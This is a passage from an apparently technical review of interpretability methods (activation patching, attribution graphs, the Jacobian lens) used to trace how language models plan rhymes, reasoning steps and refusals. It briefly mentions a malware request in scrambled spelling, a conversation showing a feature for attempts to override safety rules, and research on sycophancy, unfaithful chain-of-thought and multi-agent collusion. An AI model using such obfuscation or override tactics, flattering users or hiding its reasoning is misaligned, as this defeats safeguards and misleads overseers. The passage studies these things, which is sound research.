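Only Gemma-3-27B uses the rhyme information stored at the line break. The probes also found this information in Qwen3 32B and Llama-3 70B, where it has almost no effect. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since steering at the line break also works in Gemma 2 9B. Inserting at the last word either a vector of zeros or a state from an unrelated sentence rarely produced the new rhyme, so disturbing the model isn't enough to explain the effect.

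Patching one layer at a time shows at which depth the information moves. In Gemma-3-27B, changing the last word's state works in the early layers but mostly stops working around layer 30. Changing the line break's state starts to work at about the same depth and peaks at 63% at layer 33. Attention heads probably copy the rhyme to the line break around that depth, so a change to the last word in later layers comes too late to be copied. The 63% estimate is rough, with a 95% interval of 48% to 78% and a range of 40% to 90% across the five pairs.

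Ma and Rui then looked for the heads that do the copying. Replacing the output of any single head in layers 27 to 45 at the line break had no measurable effect. They then ranked the heads by how much attention each pays from the line break to the last word, and replaced the outputs of several at once. Replacing the top three had almost no effect, but replacing the top five changed the rhyme in 46% of lines.

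That test doesn't show where the five heads got their information, because their outputs came from a run on a different prompt. So Ma and Rui added a two-stage version. First, they ran the original prompt with only the last word's state replaced and saved the outputs of the five heads at the line break. Then they ran the untouched original prompt and inserted those outputs. The rhyme changed in 57% of lines, which is 90% of the best result from replacing the whole state at one layer. Patching random sets of heads, heads that attend to the comma, or MLP outputs at the line break didn't change the rhyme.

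This is good evidence that the five heads are enough to carry a new rhyme to the line break, but weaker evidence about how much of the model's own routing they account for. The 90% figure comes from five prompt pairs, and its confidence interval extends past 100%. Ma and Rui also chose the number of heads and the comparison layer that gave the highest rates on those same pairs.

The first half of the path is also less specific than in the original algorithm. Wang and colleagues hold all other heads fixed while the sender's change travels to the receiver. In the first stage Ma and Rui describe, other heads can change too, so some of the information may reach the five heads through heads in lower layers.

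Their experiment doesn't identify the heads that read the line break later, but Maar and colleagues found candidates in Gemma 2 9B. Two heads in layers 30 and 31 attend to the last word of the first line and to the line break from every position in the second line, but they contribute significantly to the prediction only at some positions, usually near the end of the line. This is close to what one would expect from a delayed effect, since the information is available throughout the line but mostly used where the rhyme is due. When Maar and colleagues replaced only these two heads' outputs at the last token with those from a steered run, the effect was similar to steering the model. The same heads contributed little when the model answered questions, so planning an answer seems to use a different route.

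### Routing heads in two small models

Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, looked for attention heads that carry a rhyme in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. ("Prolepsis" is Jacopin's term for an early commitment that later layers don't correct.) In one poem, the third line ended in "about". Jacopin suppressed the features for that rhyme and injected a feature for "around" at each position in turn. The probability of "around" rose from about 0.00000005 to 0.457 at one position and barely changed at all the others.

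Jacopin then compared the attention patterns of all 208 heads in Gemma with and without the intervention. A head in layer 21 changed most, attending less to the position of the intervention, while a head in layer 20 attended to it more. Jacopin proposed that such heads carry the decision to the output. In Llama, a different head dominated for each of the four prompts.

The first version of the study called the effective position the planning site and presented the result as a replication of the Haiku experiment. A revision in July 2026 corrected this. The effective position is the last token of the prompt, right before the rhyme, but in Haiku it was the line break. Further experiments had shown that the same intervention at the line break does not affect the rhyme in these models.

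The correction also weakens the case for the routing heads. If the intervention acts at the position where the model predicts the rhyme, no head has to carry information there from an earlier position. A change in a head's attention shows that the intervention affected the head, but not that the head affects the rhyme. To show that, Jacopin would have had to patch the head's output. The measurements in Gemma come from a single prompt for each of two transcoders, so it isn't clear that the same heads would stand out in another poem.

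A control from Jacopin's later stress test suggests that the position of the strongest effect isn't very informative. Randomly chosen features also had their strongest effect at the last token, in 10 of 10 draws for Gemma and 9 of 10 for Llama, though the effect was far smaller than for the real rhyme feature. Any vector that promotes a word tends to work best right before the model predicts that word.

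The evidence on the line break is stronger. When Jacopin copied the line break's whole state between matched poems in Gemma 2 2B, the rhyme hardly ever changed, even though the two states differed (cosine similarity 0.925). The line break therefore contains some trace of the rhyme word, but the model doesn't seem to use it for the rhyme. This agrees with what Ma and Rui found in nearly all their models. Jacopin's result covers only one model because Llama 3.2 1B rhymed in at most 8% of lines on the required kind of poem, which was too rare to detect a change.

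### Choices that appear in the reasoning before the answer

Rhymes are convenient to study because the planned word has an obvious place. Saha Roy studied a less artificial task, in which Qwen3-14B reads a hospital discharge summary, reasons in writing, and assigns diagnosis codes from a list of 5,651. A code such as N18.9 starts with a letter for a broad clinical area, and the model writes that letter as a separate token, so it chooses the area in one token. The question is how early in the reasoning the model's state already determines that choice.

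To find out, Saha Roy cut the reasoning off at earlier and earlier points, added "So the code here is", and checked whether the model still clearly favoured the letter it had originally written. For 36% of 2,064 codes, the model clearly favoured that letter at some point in the reasoning since the previous code, a median of seven tokens before the letter. Another 29% had the same area as an earlier code and seemed to inherit it. For 32%, the added phrase never produced a clear preference.

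Different heads mattered at different times. Saha Roy ablated 16 heads, mostly in the middle layers, over the 64 tokens up to the point where the choice could first be elicited. This eliminated the preference for the right letter when the model was made to answer early. Ablating the 16 heads that matter most when the model writes the letter removed only 16% of the preference at those earlier positions. When Saha Roy ablated each set at the added phrase instead, the second set had the larger effect.

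This looks like a delayed effect from mid-layer heads in the prose to a letter several tokens later, though the early answer is artificial because the model would normally have kept reasoning. Saha Roy therefore repeated the first ablation, kept the model's original wording up to the code, and measured the preference at the real letter. The preference fell by a median of 0.84 nats (a unit of log-odds), compared with 4.46 for the early answer. Where the effect on the early answer was larger than one nat, typically 23% of it carried through to the real letter.

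Saha Roy concludes that a choice that can be elicited early isn't yet decided, and that the model largely works it out again at the code. This is supported by another experiment, in which replacing the state at the code position with one from a different code had no effect before layer 16, but switched the model's preference to the other letter from layer 24 on. The information must therefore reach that position in the layers between, where heads attend to the earlier text.

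The 23% figure probably understates the total influence of the mid-layer heads, because the experiment kept the wording fixed. In about a third of cases, the choice first became available at a word from the code's own description. The ablation left that word in the text, so the model could read it again when it wrote the letter. If the model had been free to continue in its own words after the ablation, it might have written something else and arrived at a different code. The experiment measures the part of the influence that passes through attention alone. That part is small, but it was larger than for random heads in 99 of 100 documents.

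### Where the method runs out

Every experiment in this section needed a pair of texts that differ in the feature being traced. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them finds components that respond to the change of person, but not those that establish that the answer should be a country, because the answer to both is a country. Likewise, swapping "fright" for "fear" finds what carries the rhyme sound, but not what makes the model write a rhyme at all. The researcher also has to know which later outcome to measure. Choosing the texts and the outcome is easy for a couplet, but it is much less clear how to choose them if a model has formed a goal that the prompt never mentions.

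A researcher who patches in only one direction can miss real parts of the route. Breaking one of two redundant components may change nothing, as with the two stored copies of Austin. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that if the model needs both components, copying only one of them into a run that lacks the behaviour also changes nothing. Redundancy can hide the effect of several heads at once. In GPT-2 small, removing all three of the main heads that copy "Mary" lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over. In Gemma-3-27B, three heads had almost no effect and five accounted for most of the effect, which shows that testing heads one by one can miss a route completely.

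Attention weight is a convenient way to choose which heads to combine, but a head can attend strongly to a word without passing on anything that matters. In the two-stage test by Ma and Rui, going from five heads to 15 lowered the success rate from 57% to 32%, so some heads that attend to the rhyme word may work against the change. Saha Roy checked the attention patterns of several heads by blocking their attention to particular text. Blocking one head's attention to an earlier, similar code removed the head's whole effect, but blocking another's attention to the list entries for the chosen clinical area removed only a third of its effect.

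Hanna and Ameisen used a better criterion to choose heads in Qwen-3. They ablated the features that recognise an approaching line ending and picked the five heads whose attention to the end of the first line fell most. This ties the choice of heads to a mechanism that affects rhyming, since amplifying the same features made all but the smallest model rhyme more than two tokens too early.

Patching can also create states that the model would never produce. After a patch at the line break, the column there encodes "fear" while the column next to it still encodes "fright". Ma and Rui acknowledge that the inserted state might influence the rhyme even if the model doesn't normally use information from that position while it writes. In Jacopin's interventions, the features meant to be suppressed were already inactive at the position where the intervention worked, so "suppressing" them added a new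 vector in the opposite direction.

The search also becomes expensive very quickly. For a model with $L$ layers and $H$ heads per layer, the number of links from a head at one position to a head in a higher layer at a later position, within a stretch of $T$ tokens, is

$$\binom{T}{2}\binom{L}{2}H^2$$

Qwen3-14B has 40 layers of 40 heads, so a stretch of eight tokens has about 35 million such links. A stretch of 16 tokens has about 150 million, and there are far more routes with another stop in between. If the model writes freely, each test also needs many samples. Ma and Rui generated 100 lines for every combination of layer and position. To keep the search for heads manageable, they looked only at the line break, at 19 layers, and at heads with high attention weights, which they could do because they already had a good idea of where the rhyme would be.

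Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching whole residual-stream states first, then smaller components, and using path patching last. Gradients can speed up the first steps by estimating the effect of every head at once, as in Saha Roy's study. But this requires a score that changes smoothly, such as the logit of a known word in a fixed text, so it doesn't work when the score is whether a freely written line ends in a rhyme.

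## What do attribution graphs capture, and what do they leave out?

Patching tests one route at a time, which is slow when there are millions of routes. An attribution graph estimates the effects of many routes at once by working backwards from a chosen output, usually one token. Lindsey and colleagues found the planned "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku this way. Whether the graph shows a delayed effect depends heavily on which output the researcher starts from.

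### How researchers build the graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, begin by training a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the model's MLPs. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell} a^{\ell'}$$

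Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream that the MLP in layer $\ell$ reads, $a^\ell$ lists the feature activations, and $\hat y^\ell$ approximates the MLP's output. JumpReLU sets activations below a threshold to zero, and training keeps the number of active features small.

The imitation is imperfect, so for each prompt the researchers add a fixed correction at every layer and position to make up the difference. They also freeze the attention patterns (how much weight each head gives each position) and the scaling factors that normalise the residual stream, keeping both at their values from the real run. Features then affect each other linearly.

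The nodes of the graph are the active features at each position, the prompt's token embeddings, the corrections (called error nodes), and the logits of likely next tokens. The edge from a feature $s$ to a node $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is how much each unit of it adds to the input of $t$ without passing through another feature. Hanna and Ameisen point out that these direct effects are exact, given the frozen quantities.

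Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the graph needs pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and divide it by the total entering the same node. If $\bar A$ is the matrix of these shares, then

$$B = \bar A + \bar A^2 + \bar A^3 + \dots = (I - \bar A)^{-1} - I$$

gives the influence of each node on every other along paths of any length. They keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the logits, which typically removes nine nodes in ten.

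### The same feature in two graphs

Suppose a feature for Austin is active at "Texas" in "The capital of Texas is Austin". One graph explains the prediction of "is" and another explains the prediction of "Austin". The table gives invented edge weights.

| Word explained | Edge | Weight | Share of input |
|---|---|---|---|
| is | singular-noun feature → logit of "is" | 4.95 | 0.99 |
| is | Austin feature → logit of "is" | 0.05 | 0.01 |
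| Austin | "say Austin" feature → logit of "Austin" | 4.00 | 0.80 |
| Austin | Austin feature → logit of "Austin" | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Austin | Austin feature → "say Austin" feature | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| Austin | "capital" feature → "say Austin" feature | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Pruning removes the Austin feature from the graph for "is", where its influence is 0.01, but keeps it in the graph for "Austin", where its influence is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.80. The feature's activation at "Texas" is the same in both cases.

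After the model writes the sentence, the researcher can see that "Austin" is worth tracing. But a long answer may contain a thousand words to trace, and a plan the model drops may leave no word to start from. The researcher can trace the logit of a word the model didn't write, but has to guess both the word and its position.

### What attention moves and where it looks

Any edge between two positions passes through attention. The original graph includes the information a head moves (its values) but treats the head's attention pattern, which its queries and keys set, as fixed. This matters for delayed effects because a stored state can affect a later word just by drawing attention to its position, and the graph has no edge for that effect.

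Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". Their attribution graph traces this output to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. For a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the option labelled B but leaves out how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases.

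An edge also doesn't show which positions information passes through, because it sums the effects of every chain of attention heads between two features, including chains that pass through a third position. In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui found heads that copy the rhyme to the line break. If no feature at the line break captures the rhyme, a graph could show only an edge from the end of the first line to the end of the second.

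Freezing attention affects some behaviours less than others. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) studies vectors that make a model refuse or comply, and finds that freezing all attention scores reduces their performance by only 8.75%. These vectors therefore work mainly through the information that attention moves. States that the model computes without steering may work differently.

### Attributing attention to pairs of features

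Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to explain where heads look. A head's attention score depends on the residual stream at the current position, $x_q$, and at the position it might attend to, $x_k$. If both are sums of feature directions $v$ with activations $a$ and $b$, the score splits into one term for each pair of features:

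$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j\, v_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j + \text{bias and error terms}$$

The matrix $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key weights. A large positive term means that this pair makes the head attend more strongly.

The researchers also need to know which attention heads carry each edge, but the number of possible chains of heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. Kamath and colleagues therefore use sparse autoencoders at every layer to rewrite the residual stream itself as features. Each edge then spans one layer, and they can divide its attention part among that layer's heads. But steps through the MLPs are no longer linear, so the explanation may apply only to the prompt being studied.

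In the "Aunt Sally" example, the important heads respond to a "name of an aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally". The researchers scaled this feature only where it entered the heads' attention scores, leaving what the heads copied unchanged. With enough negative scaling, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. This is good evidence of a delayed effect that works entirely by directing attention. The researchers had to intervene on 3% to 10% of all heads, probably because other heads compensated. When they froze the other heads' attention, they needed fewer than half as many.

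Haiku's multiple-choice answer depended on a "correct answer" feature at the correct option. Suppressing the feature there and adding it to a wrong option changed Haiku's choice.

In another case study, Haiku was asked whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and others did so when they clashed. Haiku didn't seem to work out the colour and then compare it with "yellow", as the researchers had expected. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seemed to check whether 18 + 5 = 23.

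These examples come from a few selected prompts in one model, and the explanations are still incomplete. Positions compete for a head's attention, so a high score at one position can have little effect if another position scores higher. The method gives the scores at every position, but researchers have to find the important competing positions by hand. In the multiple-choice case, they also couldn't explain how the "correct answer" feature arose, because error nodes hid its inputs from other positions.

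### Averaging over a continuation

Tracing several tokens makes the graph less dependent on one choice. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected tokens in a model's reasoning to build a graph for each sentence. Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, average over a whole continuation of $T$ tokens:

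$$\bar A_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_{j \to y_t}$$

Here $j$ is a feature at a position in the prompt and $y_t$ is the continuation's $t$-th token. If the Austin feature adds 3 to one later token's logit and nothing to the other five, its average is 0.5, so the average keeps a feature that the next-token graph would drop. But a feature that adds 0.5 to all six logits, including the next token's, gets the same score, and positive and negative effects can cancel out. Comparing later effects with the effect on the next token, as Rofin and colleagues do with $Q$, would separate these cases. The average also includes only direct effects from the prompt, not effects that pass through other features.

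Cho and colleagues sampled 500 answers from Qwen3-8B to each of 300 ambiguous questions. They grouped the answers by both meaning and average attribution, then strengthened or weakened the top features of one representative answer per group. The correlation between intervention strength and the change in the group's logits ranged from 0.20 to 0.35 across settings. It ranged from −0.13 to 0.05 when they grouped answers by meaning alone, and from 0.10 to 0.22 when they used a random answer from the original group. The effect is consistent but modest, and the experiment tests the grouping more than the averaging.

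A smaller experiment on Qwen3-4B tests the averaging more directly. Features chosen by averaging over the whole continuation shifted the logits more than features chosen from the first token, the last token or the first five. With the full average, the shift ranged from −0.093 at full suppression to 0.232 at full amplification. The researchers probably measured the shift across the whole continuation, which would give the full average an advantage in this comparison.

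In the same study, the prompt's influence was strongest for the first one or two tokens of the continuation, but at the 31st it was still more than half its peak. By the 30th token, the model's own earlier output accounted for about 55% of the attribution. The top features changed sooner. Once two tokens of one continuation were more than about ten tokens apart, they shared no more top features than tokens from different continuations of the same prompt. A graph for the next token is therefore a poor guide to which features will influence a token ten positions later.

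### One node for a whole turn

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, average the activations instead. They take the mean residual stream over each turn of a conversation and train a sparse autoencoder on these means. Details of individual words tend to average out, while topic, tone and similar properties remain. The edge from feature $A$ in one turn to feature $B$ in another is

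$$W_{A \to B} = \frac{1}{|T_A|}\sum_{t \in T_A} \alpha_{A,t}\,(\hat d_A \cdot g_t)$$

where $T_A$ is the set of tokens in the earlier turn, $\alpha_{A,t}$ is the activation of $A$, $\hat d_A$ is its direction, and $g_t$ measures how a change at token $t$ would affect the average input to $B$. For a conversation of ten turns and 250 tokens, a graph over four layers has about 5,000 candidate nodes instead of 128,000.

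Their first test used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and a system prompt with 12 paragraphs, each with a different instruction. Each of eight questions targeted one paragraph. That paragraph always received a larger share of the attribution than it did for a neutral request, but only by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points. For the question "What is 347 multiplied by 28?", the share of the paragraph on mathematics rose from 6.2% to 7.0%, which is below the 8.3% that an even split would give. Without the neutral request for comparison, that paragraph would not have stood out in the graph. Features for individual tokens gave similar increases, so the main benefit of averaging here was a smaller graph.

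Der and colleagues also traced one 14-turn conversation in which the model first refused, then complied, and finally produced repetitive text. The graph linked the repetition to a feature for attempts to override safety rules, and linked that feature to others for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers in earlier turns. This one example shows what a turn-level graph can reveal, but they picked out the chain by hand from about 1,300 nodes.

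The intervention checks are broader, covering the 40 strongest edges between layers in each of 300 conversations. Each check added the source feature's direction throughout its turn and measured the change in the target. The sign of the change matched the edge's sign nearly 100% of the time on average, and at least 95% of the time in every graph. The size of the change also correlated with the edge's strength, but less well for turn-averaged features than for ordinary ones. The correlation was also weaker in longer conversations, so the method is less accurate in the conversations it is meant for. The method also can't show a plan forming and taking effect within one turn, as can happen when a model writes a couplet.

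### Starting from a behaviour

A refusal can begin with "Sorry", "I can't" or many other words, so an attribution graph for one of these openings explains only part of the behaviour. Researchers can instead start from a direction that represents refusal as a whole. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* uses the gradient of the activation along such a direction to find the earlier features that would change it most, then tests those features by steering.

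*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) traces what produces a direction in a model's activations and what carries its effect to the output. For refusal, a small set of connections was enough to produce the direction's component in the activations. Removing those connections weakened refusal, and restoring only that component recovered most of the effect at the end of the prompt. For sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the connections that produced the direction were much more widespread, and replacing only the direction's component explained less than a third of the natural change in behaviour. A single direction may therefore represent refusal fairly well but miss most of another behaviour.

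The starting point can also be a concept that the model isn't about to express. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, give the example of a report that quotes an abusive message. The next word may be harmless, so a graph for it need not show how the model recognised the abuse. They start from the score of a linear probe instead:

$$S = \theta^\top x_\ell$$

where $\theta$ is the probe's direction for the concept and $x_\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$.

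For each prompt, researchers built one graph from the probe score and another from the next token, then removed the features that appeared in only one of them. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the features found only in the toxicity-probe graph lowered the average probe score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the most likely next token. Removing the features found only in the next-token graph changed the next token every time and lowered the probe score by 0.7. Next-token graphs can therefore leave out features that strongly affect what the model represents.

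The separation was less clean for truthfulness, where removing the concept-only features changed the next token in 25% of cases. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing them had almost no effect on the truthfulness score. These experiments also didn't test for a delayed effect, because Palit and colleagues measured the probe score and the next token but not the later text. Letting the model continue generating text after removing the toxicity features would test for one.

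### How faithful is the replacement?

With its corrections, the replacement gives exactly the same output as the model on the original prompt, but this is weak evidence that it works in the same way. Without corrections, the best replacement for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as that model in 50% of a set of moderately difficult cases. The normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5% for that model and 21.7% for Haiku.

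Interventions are a better test of the graphs. Ameisen and colleagues removed features from the 18-layer model on 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with those the graphs implied, finding a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same change to the model and to the replacement model. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, so long chains of influence are less reliable than individual links.

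The interventions used to support particular graphs are also weaker tests than they appear. The researchers often set features to negative values instead of zero, and they usually reported the range of layers where the effect was largest. When attention is frozen, an intervention is almost certain to confirm a direct edge between two features, so the meaningful test is whether the change then spreads to other features as the graph predicts.

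A cross-layer transcoder can also simplify the mechanism it is supposed to reveal. On a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, features for the city and the country seemed to reinforce each other over several layers, but the cross-layer transcoder reduced this to a few features in the first layer. Graphs normally show only active features, so they leave out those the model has suppressed. For example, when Haiku recognises a name, it suppresses features that represent being unable to answer.

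Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so tracing backwards stops at one. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. A stored plan could be hidden in the same way if Haiku represented a planned rhyme in a form that the transcoder hadn't learned. The graph might then lead back to an error node at the line break, and the researcher would know that something there mattered but would need another method to find out what.

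## Can a lens read what a model may say later?

An attribution graph can lead back to a state at a line break that the transcoder can't describe. A lens needs no transcoder, because it turns an activation directly into a ranked list of words from the model's vocabulary. Older lenses mostly list candidates for the next word. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens in July. It lists words that the activation tends to make more likely, either now or later. In principle, it could list "Austin" at "Texas", while the model is predicting "is".

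### Two lenses that favour the next word

The logit lens, which applies the unembedding partway up a column, can be written as

$$\mathrm{logit\ lens}(h_i^\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_i^\ell)\big)$$

Here norm is the model's final normalisation, which rescales the vector. A word ranks high only if the activation already points in the direction that would make the model write it immediately. Using the lens also assumes that middle layers represent a word along the same direction as the last layer, and this assumption is less accurate for earlier layers.

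The tuned lens corrects for the change in directions with a learned linear map and a constant for each layer. Researchers train these to match the model's final prediction, so it is good at predicting the next token but poor at revealing the steps before it. On one prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to get from a description of Mars to the answer "red". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way up the network, while the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". In the lowest third of the layers, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came entirely from the constant, which doesn't depend on the activation.

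### From a small change to a list of words

Suppose a researcher makes a small change $\delta$ to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $i$, and keeps the text fixed. The final residual stream at the same or a later position $j$ then changes by approximately

$$\Delta h_j^L \approx \frac{\partial h_j^L}{\partial h_i^\ell}\,\delta \qquad (j \ge i)$$

The matrix of derivatives is called a Jacobian. The change travels up the column when $j = i$ and through attention when $j > i$. Multiplying the result by $W_U$ gives the approximate change in the logits.

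In a single text, the Jacobian depends on what the model happens to be doing with the information. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average it over positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, which gives one matrix per layer:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,i,\;j \ge i,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_j^L}{\partial h_i^\ell}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_i^\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_i^\ell)\big)$$

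Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. The change is usually measured at the second-to-last layer, because including the last layer sometimes made the word lists noisier.

Each word $w$ also has a direction, $v_w = J_\ell^\top u_w$, where $u_w$ is the word's row in the unembedding. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) explains that a small step along $v_w$ raises the word's score more, on average over contexts, than a step of the same size in any other direction. Researchers can therefore use the same vector to look for a word and to steer towards it. Reading is less well justified than steering, because the lens applies a derivative, which describes small changes, to the whole activation.

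To compare the three lenses, Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts. In each prompt, the model had to work out a known word that was neither in the text nor the next token. The Jacobian lens recovered these words best on all six sets, though only slightly better than the logit lens on two of them. It was the worst of the three at predicting the next token.

### Exchanging one concept for another

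To find out whether a model uses a word that the lens finds, Gurnee and colleagues swap it for another. Let $V = [v_s\; v_t]$ contain the directions for the original word and its replacement. They compute how much of each is present, exchange the two amounts and leave the rest of the activation alone:

$$c = V^\dagger h, \qquad h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

The function $\sigma$ swaps the two entries of $c$. If the directions were perpendicular unit vectors present in amounts 3 and 0.5, the swap would subtract 2.5 units of the first and add 2.5 units of the second. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) points out that directions for different words can overlap. The method therefore uses the pseudoinverse $V^\dagger$ to separate their contributions.

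One swap tests whether the model plans a rhyme, as the "rabbit" experiments did. After "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". The lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line. When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", "coming" became "morning" and the line ended in "light". The new ending is weak evidence of planning, because the swap was active at every position, including where the model chose the last word. The change to "morning" is better evidence, since that word sets up "light". But the experiment used only one couplet, and because the swap was also active just before "morning", it doesn't show that attention carried a plan there from the line break.

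The larger tests concern unspoken steps in reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model must first identify the spider. Changing that unspoken step from "spider" to "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping an intermediate word, such as "spider", took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answer, such as "8". If the first swap worked only because the "spider" direction overlapped with the "8" direction, both should take effect at the same depth, so the model does seem to compute the answer from the intermediate word. This is good evidence that the lens finds steps the model uses, but not evidence of a delayed effect, because the answer is the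 next token.

The same swap also works for different questions. Exchanging "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. The swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, and in 101 at double strength. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of 48 country trials and none of 48 number trials. Most failures occurred where the lens had detected little of the original concept.

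### Concepts held while the model writes something else

To separate what a model holds from what it is about to write, Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the lens showed "orange" over a range of layers and switched to the next piece of the word, "edly", only in the last few. When the instruction was to work out 3² − 2, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". The concept almost never appeared when the prompt didn't mention it. But merely mentioning it worked nearly as well as telling the model to concentrate on it, so part of the effect is priming. Nothing the model wrote afterwards depended on the fruit, so the experiment shows that the model stored the concept but doesn't test whether the stored concept affects later output.

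In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of invited responses, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache suggested testing whether two such tasks interfere. Gurnee and colleagues then added an experiment in which two concepts appeared at the same position about as often as expected by chance. A concept and a calculation mostly appeared at separate positions. Where one was among the top ten words, the other was too in only 9% of cases, compared with 29% expected by chance. Someone who reads a single position could therefore miss content that is visible one token later.

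Another experiment comes closer to testing for delayed effects. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what it detected. They added the direction for a word such as "lightning" throughout the user's message. In most trials, the model named the word when it reported the thought. The added direction didn't make it write "lightning" before that point in the reply. A change at the positions of the user's message thus affected one later word and left the words before it largely unchanged.

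Gurnee and colleagues also looked for the attention heads that carry such content forward. They used the weights to pick the 1% of heads in the middle layers that copy lens directions most strongly and faithfully, and set their outputs to zero. The model then reported the implanted word 9% of the time, down from 54%, while removing the same number of random heads didn't lower the rate. On ordinary text, removing the selected heads changed the most likely next token at 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. It changed the lens readings more. In the most affected layers, 67% of the lens's top 25 words remained in the list, compared with 86% for random heads. These heads seem to matter more for what later positions contain than for the next token.

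The researchers had supplied "lightning" themselves. For content they didn't supply, the evidence is only correlational. In seven prompts, they asked the model to think of an item but not reveal it yet. The item the model later named was typically at or near the top of the lens's ranking while the model was still reading the request. This was usually not true of the base model, before it was trained as an assistant.

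### Computation that bypasses the readable concepts

Tasks differ in how much they depend on what the lens shows. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest lens directions at every position, over a range of layers, except those for words the intact model was likely to write next. When they used the widest range of layers, accuracy on the two-step questions fell almost to zero. Performance on translation, summarising, analogies and sonnet writing fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Performance barely changed on multiple-choice questions, judging the sentiment of a text and finding an answer in a passage. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because it could read the intermediate results back from the text.

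More specific swaps show that a model can use the same information in two ways. The researchers swapped Spanish for French in eight passages, and line lengths in the forties for lengths in the sixties in eleven others. The table gives a typical example of each task.

| Task | Information visible in the lens? | Result of the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Yes | "Spanish" becomes "French" |
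| Name an author who wrote in that language | Yes | García Márquez becomes Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Yes | Still fluent Spanish |
| State the length of a line | Yes | "46" becomes "65" |
| Give the first letter of that number | Yes | "F" becomes "S" |
| Break a new line at the right width | No | Unchanged |

Line-breaking is the important case for delayed effects because a model has to keep track of the line's length over many words, even though the length hardly matters for the next word until the line is nearly full. Next-token explanations tend to miss this kind of stored information. The Jacobian lens also misses the length unless the model has to report it or calculate with it.

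The opposite problem occurs when the model continues in Spanish. "Spanish" appears in the lens, but changing it has no effect. This result is a little weaker than it looks, because the researchers swapped the language only at the words of the question, not at every position as they did with line length. The model could therefore still attend to unaltered Spanish text in the passage.

Gurnee and colleagues call the unaffected tasks automatic, but say they cannot predict which tasks will be. Even a single calculation can be partly automatic. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, swapping the intermediate results 21 or 42 changed the answer as arithmetic would require, but swapping 4 or 17 had essentially no effect. The first addition apparently happened outside the readable concepts.

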